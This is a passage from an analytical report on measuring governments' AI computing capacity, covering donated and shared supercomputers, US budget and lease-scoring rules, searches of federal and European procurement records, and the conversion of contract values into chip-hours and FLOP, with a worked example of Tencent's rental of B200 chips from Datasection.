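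Donations to research are larger still. The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science, began in November 2025 and relies heavily on contributions from companies. In July 2026 Google offered it $40 million of AI tokens and cloud credits (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). By October, 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A month later Darío Gil, the department official who leads the programme, put partners' contributions of computing resources and technology at $2.5 billion, for a first group of 297 projects (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*).

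Adding the two totals would probably count many of the same gifts twice. Both totals also combine chip time with software and other technology, and they may be too high. An industry executive told Host that companies were contributing in the hope of future revenue, and a company that wants credit for its generosity has a strong incentive to value its gift at full price. A project may also finish without using all its credits. Individual projects offer better evidence, because scientists often name the machine in their papers and sometimes report the hours they used.

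### Machines that companies pay for

The Energy Department has also found companies willing to pay for entire supercomputers. In October 2025 it announced a $1 billion partnership with the chip maker AMD for two machines, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Reuters' *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025) quotes a department official as saying that the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power. AMD describes the $1 billion as a mix of private and public funding, so taxpayers are evidently paying part of it, but how much is not clear from the total.

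Lux opened to scientific users in November 2026, and Discovery should be ready in 2029. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* estimates from published performance figures that Lux has about 4,030 AI chips in some 504 nodes (servers with eight chips each). The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the machine for the department, offers 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half go to the Genesis Mission. AMD will use some of the other half for its own development and testing, and the rest is for paying customers, public or private.

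These figures make Lux easier to count than most rented compute. At eight chips per node, 3.5 million node-hours a year equals 28 million chip-hours, and the Genesis Mission's half is 14 million. This total can be worked out from the laboratory's page for prospective users, who need to know how much time is available on the machine. It could not be worked out from budget documents alone, even if they showed the department's share of the cost.

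The plans at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois are bigger and less settled. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), DOE promises a machine called Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to Marshall's *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (2025), the department gave no cost for the project and no delivery date for Solstice.

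In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help build and use a centre of the same size, again with Nvidia as a main partner. It estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Other organisations could use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve capacity (Washington Technology, 2026, *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*). This looks like the same project or a closely related one, and nine months after the first announcement the laboratory was still looking for much of the money. A tracker should list the 100,000 chips as planned and count them only once somebody installs them.

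Shared machines can be built without private finance. HammerHAI, a €55 million AI system for a computing centre in Stuttgart, has three public funders: a European Union body called the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a German federal ministry and a ministry of the state of Baden-Württemberg. HPE, which is building the system, says it will serve industry, small firms and start-ups as well as researchers. Each funder may truthfully announce that it is paying for a €55 million supercomputer, so a careless tracker could count the machine three times.

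### State-owned companies and sovereign funds

A government can also own a company that buys the chips. In May 2025, Saudi Arabia set up the AI company Humain under its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Nvidia announced that month that Humain's first phase would use 18,000 GB300 chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised exports to Humain of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. The authorisation limits deliveries and does not prove that any took place, but both figures are in chips, which makes them more useful than most contract values.

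The public evidence of this purchase came from the seller and from the government that controls exports. A search of Saudi ministries' spending could have missed the purchase, because the cost belongs in the accounts of the company and its parent fund.

Whether Humain's computing capacity counts as government compute depends on who uses it. Humain also sells computing to private customers, so it would be wrong to treat all its chips as a ministry's. But a state that owns the company can probably get access more easily than an ordinary customer. It makes sense to list such chips separately, as capacity the state owns through a company, and to count them as government use only where there is evidence that a public body uses them. If a ministry then rents time from the company, the contract adds a payment to the record but no new chips.

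### How far US budget rules restrict free or shared compute

Two long-standing rules protect Congress's constitutional power over spending. Officials who receive money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury unless a law allows otherwise, and agencies may not supplement, or "augment", their appropriations with outside money. If a cloud company gave an agency $10 million in cash to spend on computing, the agency would need specific legal authority to keep it.

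If the company gave $10 million of computing instead, the position would be different. GAO's *General Services Administration* (2003) considers a plan for estate agents to find offices for the government free of charge and collect commissions from landlords. GAO decided this was not an augmentation because the agency received services, not money. It had reached the same view when the Federal Communications Commission accepted free space at a trade show. A cloud credit that the agency can exchange only for computing seems closer to free exhibition space than to cash, though neither decision was about computing.

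A second rule, in the Antideficiency Act, bars agencies from accepting voluntary services except in certain emergencies. It is meant to prevent a supposed volunteer from billing the government later and leaving Congress to find the money. But GAO has held since 1928 that services under a formal contract are not "voluntary" in this sense. In that first case, a stenographer's firm recorded Federal Trade Commission hearings and gave the commission free transcripts in return for the exclusive right to sell copies to the public. A cloud company can apparently satisfy the rule in much the same way, by signing an agreement that the government owes it nothing.

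Free contracts leave a gap in congressional control. *No-Cost Contracts Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), a GAO guide, addresses whether an agency may use one to obtain something that its appropriation could not lawfully pay for. GAO had no case law on the point and said only that such a contract would not break the voluntary-services rule. It also had not decided a case about free property, such as a donated server, although Congress has authorized some agencies, including the Energy Department, to accept gifts of property. The guide also explains that the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply to contracts that use no appropriated funds, so a free contract may lack some of the paperwork that someone tracking compute would normally look for.

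A deep discount is simpler because an agency that pays $1 for ChatGPT is buying a commercial product at the seller's price, and it receives no money that it would have to hand over. A shared machine, however, may bring in fees from other customers, and the agency needs legal authority to keep any fees it receives.

The lease rules were designed to address another way around Congress, in which an agency rents something for so long that it has in effect bought it. The White House budget office "scores" a lease by deciding how much spending authority the agency must have and when. If the deal resembles a purchase, the agency needs authority at the start for roughly the whole value of the payments. For an ordinary lease that it can cancel, it needs only enough for the first year and any cancellation charge. Among other tests, an ordinary lease may last no more than 75 percent of the asset's useful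 life, and the present value of the payments may be no more than 90 percent of the asset's market value.

As an example with invented prices, suppose an agency leases a cluster of AI chips for three years. The cluster cost $40,000 per chip and should last five years, so the lease covers 60 percent of its life and passes the first test. At $3 per chip-hour, the agency pays $78,840 per chip over the three years. If a third of that is for electricity and staff, which do not count as payment for the asset, the remaining $52,560 would still be far above the $36,000 limit after a reasonable adjustment for paying over time. The deal would score as a purchase, and the agency would need most of the money before it started.

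Yet agencies rarely have to do this calculation for cloud computing. An ordinary cloud customer buys a service from a shared pool and has no claim to any particular machine, so there is usually no lease to score. That argument would be weaker for a cluster that a company built for one agency, especially on government land, which, under the scoring guidance, is a sign that the government bears the risk. Lux has some features of both arrangements. It is in a government laboratory and half its time is for a government programme, but AMD helped to pay for it and controls much of the other half. Anyone investigating the deal should ask the department how it scored Lux, because the answer would also show how much of the cost the department considered its own.

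### Choosing the boundaries of the count

Two careful people who include all seven routes could still reach very different totals for the same government. For Lux, one might multiply 4,030 chips by the hours in a year and get about 35 million chip-hours. Another might use the 28 million chip-hours on offer, or the 14 million for the Genesis Mission. Scientists' actual use could be lower still.

Capacity is a better measure than use of what a government could do if it put all its compute into one large job. It is also easier to check, because chips and buildings are harder to hide than software jobs. But a legislature that wants to know whether an agency trained a forbidden model will need to know what compute the agency used, which only usage records can establish. Reserved cloud time falls between capacity and use because it may go unused. A tracker can keep separate columns for capacity,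 reserved time and use, and leave a column empty when there is no evidence for it.

The next choice is whether to count only AI chips or all cloud computing. Counting everything is easier because spending records often don't separate the types, but the total will include a lot of email hosting. Counting only AI chips fits the subject better and allows comparison with export limits, which use the capacity of those chips. It will still include some non-AI work, since scientists will use Lux for conventional simulations as well as AI, and it will miss some small AI models that run well on ordinary processors. For most purposes, counting only AI chips is more useful, with a note of how much cloud spending the tracker could not classify.

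Finally, the tracker has to decide whether compute belongs to the body that pays for it or the one that uses it. Payment is easier to document and suits an auditor who wants to know where public money went. But it would count a company's donated credits as zero and assign computing that start-ups use to HammerHAI's public funders. Assigning compute to the user includes gifts and better shows what an agency can do. However, it requires more evidence and some awkward decisions, such as whether a university scientist with time on a government machine is doing the government's research or her own.

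A record can hold both names, as long as only one of them determines the total. If a federal agency buys 1.4 million chip-hours from AMD's half of Lux, the purchase will appear in the agency's contracts, but the laboratory's 28 million chip-hours already include those hours. A tracker who starts with machines would assign them to the agency and subtract them from AMD's share. Adding the agency's contract to the laboratory's capacity would count them twice.

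## Searching public contract records

Most US federal purchases leave a record that anyone can search for free. Until early 2026, the main source was the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), which dates from 1978. On February 24, 2026, GSA closed the public FPDS search page and moved the search to SAM.gov, where companies register to do business with the government. Searching there requires an account, but GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) notes that the data remain open to everyone on USAspending.gov.

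The two sites do not hold exactly the same records. In the Senate testimony *Federal Information Transparency*, Arkin (2026), a director at GAO, identified $77.5 billion of "other transaction agreements" that the Defense Department reported on SAM.gov but not on USAspending.gov for 2021 to 2025. The Pentagon's deals with leading AI companies are agreements of this kind, so SAM.gov is the better place to start.

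A typical record gives the agency, the vendor, a contract number, the amount obligated, a short description and a product and service code. It has no field for chip-hours or any other measure of computing. An investigator therefore has to search these fields one by one for contracts that might include compute, and each search misses different contracts.

### Vendor names

The first search is for the companies that sell compute. A good source of names is the list of authorised services published by FedRAMP, the government's security review programme for cloud services. Searching for each provider will find the contracts it signed directly with an agency. It will also find many contracts unrelated to AI, since Microsoft sells office software and Oracle sells databases.

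Resellers are the larger problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched contract data up to early 2023 and found 827 contracts that mentioned Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in the title or description. Any contractor can use Azure to fulfil a contract, so many of these may list a company other than Microsoft as the vendor. ECS Federal, a services firm, had received the most money from contracts mentioning AI, with more than $78 million from four contracts.

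Dollar amounts can mislead even when a search identifies the right vendor. CSET found 54 contracts with DataRobot, which sells software for building AI models. The Defense Department had twice as many of these contracts as the Department of Homeland Security, but Homeland Security appeared to have spent seven times as much. Defense contracts were more likely to list no dollar amount, so the spending gap may reflect differences in reporting more than differences in use.

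### Product and service codes

Searching by code avoids the need to guess who the vendor is. In October 2020 the White House budget office, OMB, replaced the single code for cloud computing with eight:

| Code | What it covers | Relevance to AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| DB10, compute | Rented servers and mainframes | Closest match, but includes ordinary processors |
| DC10, data centre | Off-site data centres run by other companies | May include rented clusters of AI chips |
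| DH10, platform | Databases and the software that connects applications | Some |
| DA10, business applications | Software subscriptions and help with developing software | Probably includes chatbots |
| DK10, DG10, DF10 and DE10 | Storage, networks, IT management, and services for end users such as help desks | Mostly little |

None of the codes separates AI chips from other processors. A search also has to include the old code, because an agency may still be adding money to a contract it signed before 2020.

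GAO tested these codes for its June 2026 cloud study. It picked out the contracts with cloud codes from the 2022 records of 24 major agencies, which account for over 99 percent of reported federal contract spending. It then sent each agency its list and asked whether the contracts and total were right. Sixteen agencies reported problems. Two found contracts with the wrong code, and five could not validate their lists.

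The most common complaint, from 13 agencies, was that the codes did not separate cloud services from other purchases. These agencies had used other codes for contracts in which cloud services were a secondary purchase, and had used cloud codes for contracts that also covered other things. GAO concluded that the data were too imprecise to calculate total cloud spending and left the amounts out of its report.

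Searching by code can overstate or understate cloud spending because OMB allows only one code per contract, for its main purchase. Suppose a $50 million contract includes $20 million of cloud services, $15 million of consulting and $15 million of equipment. Cloud is the largest item, so the contract gets a cloud code and the search overstates cloud spending by $30 million. If the other $30 million is all for consulting, the contract gets a consulting code and the search misses the same $20 million of cloud services.

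If both contracts exist, a search finds $50 million of cloud spending when the true figure is $40 million. The two errors partly cancel, which makes the total look more accurate than it is. Nobody can tell from the codes alone whether the national total is too high or too low.

OMB staff acknowledged the problem to GAO. Officials at nine agencies objected to OMB's use of the database as a main source on cloud contracts and said their agencies had better figures. Some agencies' internal systems can already record several codes per contract, while others record only one because the federal database requires a single code.

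GAO pointed to its many earlier recommendations on procurement data. Agencies are supposed to check their records every year and report on the quality, but none of the 24 agencies' reports for 2023 fully met OMB's requirements. Better checking would catch wrong codes and missing amounts, but it would not help with the $50 million contract, because the official who coded it followed the rule. The move to SAM.gov did not help either. Users must now confirm that their data are accurate before submitting them, but GSA left the code fields unchanged.

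### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

The same study is the source for the estimate that federal cloud spending exceeds $10 billion a year, up from $2.3 billion ten years earlier. A footnote explains that these numbers came from the agencies and the IT Dashboard, a public website about federal technology projects. GAO relied on agencies' own spending reports and rejected a total built from contract codes.

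That reporting has since shrunk. OMB began asking agencies for their cloud spending in 2012 and wanted it broken down by project from fiscal year 2019, but in 2021 it dropped the requirement, starting with fiscal year 2023. The most recent part of the trend therefore probably depends on figures that agencies gave GAO directly. GAO found in 2019 that agencies lacked consistent ways of tracking cloud spending, so some of the growth may come from better counting, though that is unlikely to explain all of a fourfold rise. The $10 billion figure shows the rough size of the market, but an outsider cannot break it down into individual contracts or check it against them.

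An investigator could estimate total cloud spending by sampling contracts. Suppose contracts with cloud codes total $2 billion and other technology contracts total $20 billion (both figures are invented). The investigator reads a random sample from each group and finds that cloud makes up 60 percent of the spending in the first and 4 percent in the second. The estimate is $1.2 billion plus $0.8 billion, or $2 billion. If the second share were actually 6 percent, the total would rise to $2.4 billion, so most of the effort should go into the contracts without cloud codes. Reading them may require freedom-of-information requests, and many agencies have long backlogs of these.

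### Keywords and the Brookings count

A keyword search covers the short descriptions that officials write for each contract. SAM.gov can search for any of the words, all of them or an exact phrase, according to its help page, *Contract Award Data*. Searching for any of the words in "cloud computing", rather than the exact phrase, could return a study of rain clouds. Product names such as "Azure" or "H100" are more precise than "AI", which can also stand for "American Indian" in a health contract.

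Keyword searches can find compute in contracts filed under unrelated codes, but only if an official mentioned it. CSET found 806 contracts that explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning, worth $536 million since 2005, with more than half of the spending in 2022. It warned that the figure was probably too low because AI is often one part of a larger service.

Another count suggests how far too low the previous one is. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) cites a Stanford figure of over $2 billion in AI contracts for fiscal year 2022 alone. That count covered companies whose services rely on AI, a much wider category than contracts that mention it. The federal government has no common definition of AI, so both counts could be reasonable.

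*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is the most recent large keyword study. Denford, Dawson and Desouza searched a commercial collection of federal contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 contracts with effective dates from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value.

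The potential value is the sum of the contract ceilings, and agencies had committed only about 8 percent of it. Much of the potential value came from contracts under which agencies price each order separately. A single contract for a wide range of work can add its entire ceiling to the total because its description mentions AI.

The $7.2 billion is a better guide to spending but still does not measure compute. It includes the contracts' other purchases, which could include consultants, research or equipment. It also omits contracts described only as "cloud services", even if an agency uses them to train models. Dividing $7.2 billion by the price of a chip-hour would therefore give a nearly meaningless estimate of compute.

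The growth rates also need care. Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by 966 percent from their previous study, but that study covered about 20 months and the new one covers about 30. Some of the detailed figures are also inconsistent. They attribute 98 percent of the spending to two industry categories, but the obligations they list for those categories total well under $1 billion. The article discloses that Amazon, a major cloud provider, donates to Brookings, and states that donors did not influence the findings. The sharp rise in AI contracting is probably real, given its size, but the study is weak evidence for any exact amount.

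### Contract vehicles and changes to contracts

A contract vehicle is a standing contract under which agencies can place orders. Each order's record includes the parent contract's number, so searching for that number brings up the orders, even those with vague descriptions. This works well for a vehicle that covers only cloud services, such as the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Adding up the public orders gives a minimum for what military offices have committed.

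Searching by contract vehicle number works badly for general-purpose vehicles, which cover many kinds of purchases. GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, which has let agencies pay for cloud services by consumption since December 2021, offers more than 25 million products and services. An investigator would have to narrow the search by code, vendor or keyword, and would then face the same problems as when searching by those alone.

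The agency that signs a contract may not be the one that uses it. This will probably become more common, because a March 2025 executive order put GSA in charge of government-wide technology contracts. Records have separate fields for the agency that awards a contract and the agency that funds it. A search for a health agency's compute should use the funding field, or it may miss orders that GSA placed on the agency's behalf.

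The investigator also has to add up every change to an order. The database covers modifications of any size, including those that reduce the amount. In the earlier example of the million chip-hours, the release of the unused $600,000 would appear as a negative entry, so counting only the original order would overstate the purchase by a quarter.

These entries also help verify announcements. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, began publishing a list of contracts it said had ended. GAO compared the list with procurement records and found no termination for 44.9 percent of 13,476 contracts, according to the National Law Review's *GAO Finds DOGE's "Wall of Receipts" Savings Claims Don't Hold Up*. Another 13.8 percent lacked the details needed to check. Anyone who removed a cloud contract from a tracker because it was on the list might have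 left out compute that the agency was still using.

### Subcontracts

When a consultancy wins a contract and rents chips to carry it out, the cloud provider's name may appear only in a subcontract record. Main contractors must report many of their direct subcontracts, and USAspending.gov publishes the reports. An investigator can search these reports for cloud providers and trace each subcontract to the agency that awarded the main contract.

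The reports are far from complete. GAO estimated that about 70 percent of a group of research awards to small businesses had at least one subcontractor or consultant, but only 10 percent of the awards it reviewed had any subaward information on USAspending.gov, according to Arkin. Some of the difference may be lawful, since small subcontracts do not have to be reported. Small research firms may also report less reliably than large cloud resellers, so the missing share may differ for cloud contracts.

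The federal definition of a reportable subcontract has long excluded supply agreements that benefit several contracts at once. A consultancy with one company-wide cloud account may therefore have nothing to report, even if it uses most of that account for a single agency.

The reports that do exist contain large errors. One grant record showed a subaward of $1 quintillion, thousands of times the annual output of the world economy, and five others showed subawards larger than the US economy. GAO also found that 26 percent of subaward records for grants unrelated to COVID-19 were probably duplicates. These errors were in grants, not contracts, but they show that basic checks were missing. In 2024 OMB issued clearer guidance on agencies' responsibility for the data, and GAO has begun another review.

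Public records usually cover only the first level of subcontractors. SAM.gov collects some reports from the second level, but only the government can use the data connection for all levels described in *Subcontracting Plan Reporting in SAM*.

### Missing and late records

The database covers only unclassified contracts above the micro-purchase threshold, below which officials can buy things with little paperwork. The threshold was $10,000 for several years and rose to $15,000 in October 2025. At $3 per chip-hour, $15,000 buys 5,000 chip-hours, which is too little to matter in most cases, but 200 such purchases would buy a million chip-hours without creating any public contract record. A $1 order for a year of ChatGPT is also far below the threshold.

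According to Arkin, 49 of the 152 federal agencies in the government's 2022 financial statements reported nothing to USAspending.gov. More than 20 of them were executive branch agencies, which together spent over $5 billion. Many may not be legally required to report, but neither the Treasury nor OMB is clearly responsible for deciding which agencies are.

Other records arrive late. Agencies generally have three business days to report an award, but the public sees Defense Department records only after 90 days. A search in early December will therefore show military contracts only up to early September. Technical faults can add to the delay. The SAM.gov alert *Contract Award Data Processing Delay* (2025) warned on December 30 that updates since December 26 had not fully reached the contract search or the subcontract reports. An apparent fall in recent purchases may disappear if the investigator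 repeats the search a few months later.

### The IT Dashboard

The IT Dashboard avoids some of these problems because it covers projects instead of contracts. OMB launched it in 2009, and it tracks technology spending at 26 agencies, which came to $102.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. A project's budget can include cloud services that the agency bought through several vendors under several codes. The site was most useful for tracking government compute while agencies still had to report how much of each project's money went to cloud services.

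The site has since become less useful. In April 2026, the federal chief information officer, Barbaccia, announced plans to close it in *Open Letter to the American Taxpayer*, calling it costly and inefficient. Agencies now report only what the law requires. OMB promised a simpler replacement but gave no date.

GAO's *IT Dashboard*, published in October 2026, also casts doubt on how well agencies maintained the dashboard. GAO compared the risk ratings of 53 projects with the agencies' own documents. It agreed with 27 ratings, found more risk than the agency reported in 24 cases and found less in two. Agencies had failed to update 21 of the ratings on time. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings* adds that nine of those belonged to the Department of Health and Human Services and that the Commerce and Defense departments disputed the findings. A wrong risk rating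 does not mean the spending figure beside it is wrong, but an investigator should check when the agency last updated a project's entry before relying on it, and should save copies of useful pages before the site closes.

### British and European records

European Union countries publish their larger public contracts on a shared website, Tenders Electronic Daily. For most services, central governments must publish contracts worth about €140,000 or more, a threshold far above the US one. Many countries also have national sites for smaller contracts. Buyers have 30 days after signing a contract to submit an award notice.

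Unlike the American system, the EU's lets a notice list additional codes alongside its main one, so the notice for a consulting contract can show that the work includes computing. The additional codes do not come with amounts, so they help an investigator find the contract but not divide up its value. Buyers can provide a partial breakdown by splitting a contract into lots, each with its own code and value. The code list dates from 2008 and has no code for cloud computing, so buyers have to choose a related one, such as data storage or general IT services, and nobody can total cloud spending by code.

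Framework agreements, the European equivalent of contract vehicles, cause further gaps. EU law does not require a separate award notice for each order under a framework, so a notice may give the maximum value of a large cloud framework while the orders that would show actual purchases are missing or appear only in a national database.

Britain left this system and now has its own website, Find a Tender. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, central government bodies publish details of contracts worth £12,000 or more. They must also publish the text of most contracts worth more than £5 million, although they can remove sensitive parts. The text could be more useful than anything in the US database, because a price list may show the machine type and hourly price. Britain still uses the European codes, so finding the right contracts is no easier. Buyers have also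 ordered much of their cloud computing through framework agreements, and older agreements continue under the previous rules.

### Signs that a search has failed

A search that returns hundreds of contracts can still have missed most of the compute. The easiest test is to look for purchases that are already known from audits or news reports. If the search misses several of them, it has probably missed others as well. Other warning signs are:

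- The total is close to a figure from a press release, which suggests that it includes ceilings instead of obligations.
- No resellers or consultancies appear among the vendors.
- Spending changes sharply in October 2020, when the codes changed, or military spending falls in the most recent three months.
- One contract accounts for most of the total, and its description covers many kinds of work.
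- Different search methods find almost entirely different contracts.

The overlap between two search methods can also give a rough estimate of how many contracts both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose a search by code finds 300 relevant contracts and a search by keyword finds 200, with 60 in both. The keyword search has found 60 of the 300 contracts known from the codes, or 20 percent. If it also finds 20 percent of all relevant contracts, there are about 1,000 in total, and the two searches, which found 440 between them, missed about 560.

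This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent, but an official who gives a contract a cloud code is also more likely to write "cloud" in the description. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out contracts that no search could find, such as classified ones, and it counts contracts instead of dollars. It is still a good reason not to treat the 440 results as the full list.

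### Possible repairs

The most direct fix would be to allow several codes per contract, with an amount for each. The $50 million contract would then always show $20 million for cloud. Some agencies' systems already accept several codes, so this seems technically feasible. The amounts would often be estimates, because an agency that pays by use does not know at signing how much it will buy. Officials could correct the estimates when they modify the contract, though this would add paperwork.

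Adding more codes would still produce only a total in dollars. A separate compute field could record the type of chip and the number of chip-hours, which an agency would take from its invoices instead of guessing in advance. There is a precedent for reporting quantities, since GSA already runs a programme that collects product descriptions, quantities and prices for sales under its schedule contracts. The field would suit rented machines much better than software, whose chip time only the provider knows. To limit the work, the requirement could apply only to large orders. Figures for sensitive programmes could go to auditors but not to the public.

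OMB could also bring back the cloud spending reports it ended in 2021, which would be cheaper than changing the contract database, but there is little sign that it wants to. In 2019 GAO recommended that OMB require at least quarterly reports of savings from cloud services, and in 2024 an OMB official said it did not intend to act on the recommendation. The IT Dashboard has also been cut back. Any new reporting duty would probably have to come from Congress.

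Arkin describes two changes that GAO has already suggested to Congress. One would require agencies to report other transaction agreements to USAspending.gov, and the other would make the Treasury responsible for deciding which agencies have to report. Both would make the records more complete without improving the information they contain about compute.

The June 2026 cloud study recommends that Congress consider adding a definition of cloud computing to the federal procurement rules, which still lack one. The government published proposed changes to several parts of those rules for public comment the day the study came out, according to FedScoop's *Outdated, conflicting guidance causes cloud procurement problems, watchdog says*. A definition would not by itself reveal any compute, but officials would need one to fill in a compute field consistently.

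## Turning contract values into amounts of compute

A search of contract records usually yields a sum of money. To convert that into compute, an analyst has to know or assume how much of the money paid for AI chips, which chips they were, and what an hour on each one cost. One wrong input can easily make the estimate ten times too high or too low.

### The formulas and their inputs

Three formulas do most of the work:

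- Chip-hours = money spent on AI chips ÷ price per chip-hour
- FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation
- Aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP per chip

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The analyst divides chip-hours by the hours in the contract's term (8,760 for a full year) to get the number of chips.

| Input | What it means | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on AI chips | Payments, or failing that obligations, minus storage, software and labour | Invoices, price lists in contracts, the provider's notices to investors |
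| Price per chip-hour | What this customer pays for this chip on a contract of this length | The contract itself, or else price indexes and providers' price pages |
| Peak speed | FLOP per second in a stated number format | The chip maker's data sheet |
| Utilisation | The share of peak speed that the job achieves | The developer's technical report, or else an assumed 30 to 50 percent for training |
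| TPP per chip | Speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers | The data sheet again, using the format that gives the highest result |

Peak speed is the easiest of these to get wrong, because chips work faster on shorter numbers and sellers tend to advertise the fastest speed. Datasection (2025), a Japanese company that rents out AI chips, advertised a cluster of 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips as delivering over 100 exaFLOPS, or about 2 × 10^16 FLOP per second for each chip, which is the speed for 4-bit numbers. Developers have commonly trained with 16-bit numbers, for which a B200's peak is about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so using the advertised speed would overstate the compute used in a 16-bit training run almost ninefold. Some developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed, so an estimate should state which format it assumes. The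 estimates below assume 16 bits.

A B200's TPP is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000.

### A worked example: Tencent's rented chips

Few government contracts have as much published detail as a deal by Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes it as $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider, but doesn't give the length of the contract, which is needed to calculate a price per hour. The provider, Datasection, gives the length in its notices to investors but doesn't name the customer, which the Financial Times identified as Tencent.

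The $1.2 billion is the sum of two contracts. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) describes one for 5,000 B200s at a planned data centre in Osaka, at $135.3 million a year for three years. Its *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) describes the other, for a site in Sydney, at $800 million over three years. DIGITIMES puts the Sydney cluster at 10,000 chips. Together, the contracts total $1.206 billion for 15,000 chips over three years. Datasection can extend both to five years, which would bring the total to about $2 billion for the same machines.

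The conversion then goes as follows:

1. 15,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 3 years = 394 million chip-hours.
2. $1.206 billion ÷ 394 million = $3.06 per chip-hour.
3. One quarter of a year costs $100.5 million and provides 32.9 million chip-hours.
4. 32.9 million × 3,600 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, at 40 percent utilisation.
5. 15,000 × 36,000 = 540 million aggregate TPP.

A customer who used the whole cluster to train one model could do about 10^26 FLOP in three months. The cluster's capacity is 45 times the 12 million TPP threshold in the new US licensing rule.

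The number of chips is slightly uncertain. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, wrote that the customer had access to "a significant portion" of the 15,000 chips. If that meant 12,000, the price would be $3.82 per chip-hour. But Datasection says the Sydney cluster is exclusively for this customer, so 15,000 is probably about right.

The purchase price is a useful check on the rent. Datasection (2025) expected to pay $272 million for the Osaka servers, or $54,400 per chip. Before electricity, buildings and staff, that comes to $2.07 an hour over three years or $1.24 over five. The Osaka rent of $3.09 would cover those costs with money left over.

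The same check gives a less plausible result for a larger Tencent deal. According to CNews' *Крупный подрядчик властей США организует китайскому ИТ-гиганту доступ к санкционным чипам* (2026), Tencent will rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years for $7 billion, which is only $1.60 per chip-hour. If Oracle paid as much for its servers as Datasection did, 36 cents of that would be left for all other costs. Perhaps the chips are a cheaper model, many of them will arrive late, or the $7 billion leaves something out. Until an analyst knows which, it would be unwise to use $1.60 to price anything else.

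### Changes after signing

The figures above describe the two companies' original deal. In December 2025 Datasection switched the Sydney chips from B200s to the newer B300s, raised the annual fee from $266 million to $297 million and added a one-off set-up fee of $74 million. With the Osaka contract unchanged, the three-year total rose by about $165 million. The number of chips stayed the same, so converting that increase at the old price would add 54 million nonexistent chip-hours.

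The effect on capacity depends on the measure. A B300 is about as fast as a B200 on 16-bit numbers, so the training estimate barely changes. But the B300 is much faster on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 54,000 to 60,000. The cluster's aggregate TPP therefore rises from 540 million to between 720 million and 780 million.

The Japanese site also changed. According to Datasection (2026), it was receiving B300s by July 2026 but was not yet in operation. W.Media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) places it in Chiba, hundreds of kilometres from Osaka. In August, Datasection announced in its *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) that full operation in Japan, Australia and Thailand would be later than planned. It had expected revenue from the first site in September 2025. An analyst who spread that contract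 evenly from that month would have credited Tencent with about 40 million chip-hours by the end of July 2026, when the site had delivered few if any.

Meanwhile, Datasection was also supplying the customer with compute from another company's machines. Datasection's *大口受注に関するお知らせ* (2025) disclosed this extra order, which brought in $25.8 million in October 2025. By early 2026 the order was bringing in an average of $33.2 million a month. Datasection never published the number or model of the chips, so the number can only be estimated as a range. $33.2 million a month would pay for about 9,000 chips at $5 per chip-hour, or about 15,000 at $3.

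Datasection then withdrew from this order, effective April 2026, in exchange for a $35 million referral fee. It calculated the fee from the profit it would have made over the rest of the contract, which suggests that the customer may have kept using the same machines without Datasection as an intermediary. If so, Datasection's revenue from the order would have dropped to zero with no change in the customer's compute.

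### Rental prices in late 2026

When a contract does not give a price, the analyst has to use a market price, which can change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and the autumn of 2026, rental prices rose by 160 percent for Nvidia's H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the older H100.

At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a B200 price of $9.52 per chip-hour, three times what Tencent agreed to pay. (A chip-hour is the same as a GPU-hour, the more common term.) The cloud provider Nebius has charged $8.50 for a B200 on demand since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. But the price comparison site GPUTable listed a B200 from $3.06 in its *Live Cloud GPU Prices*.

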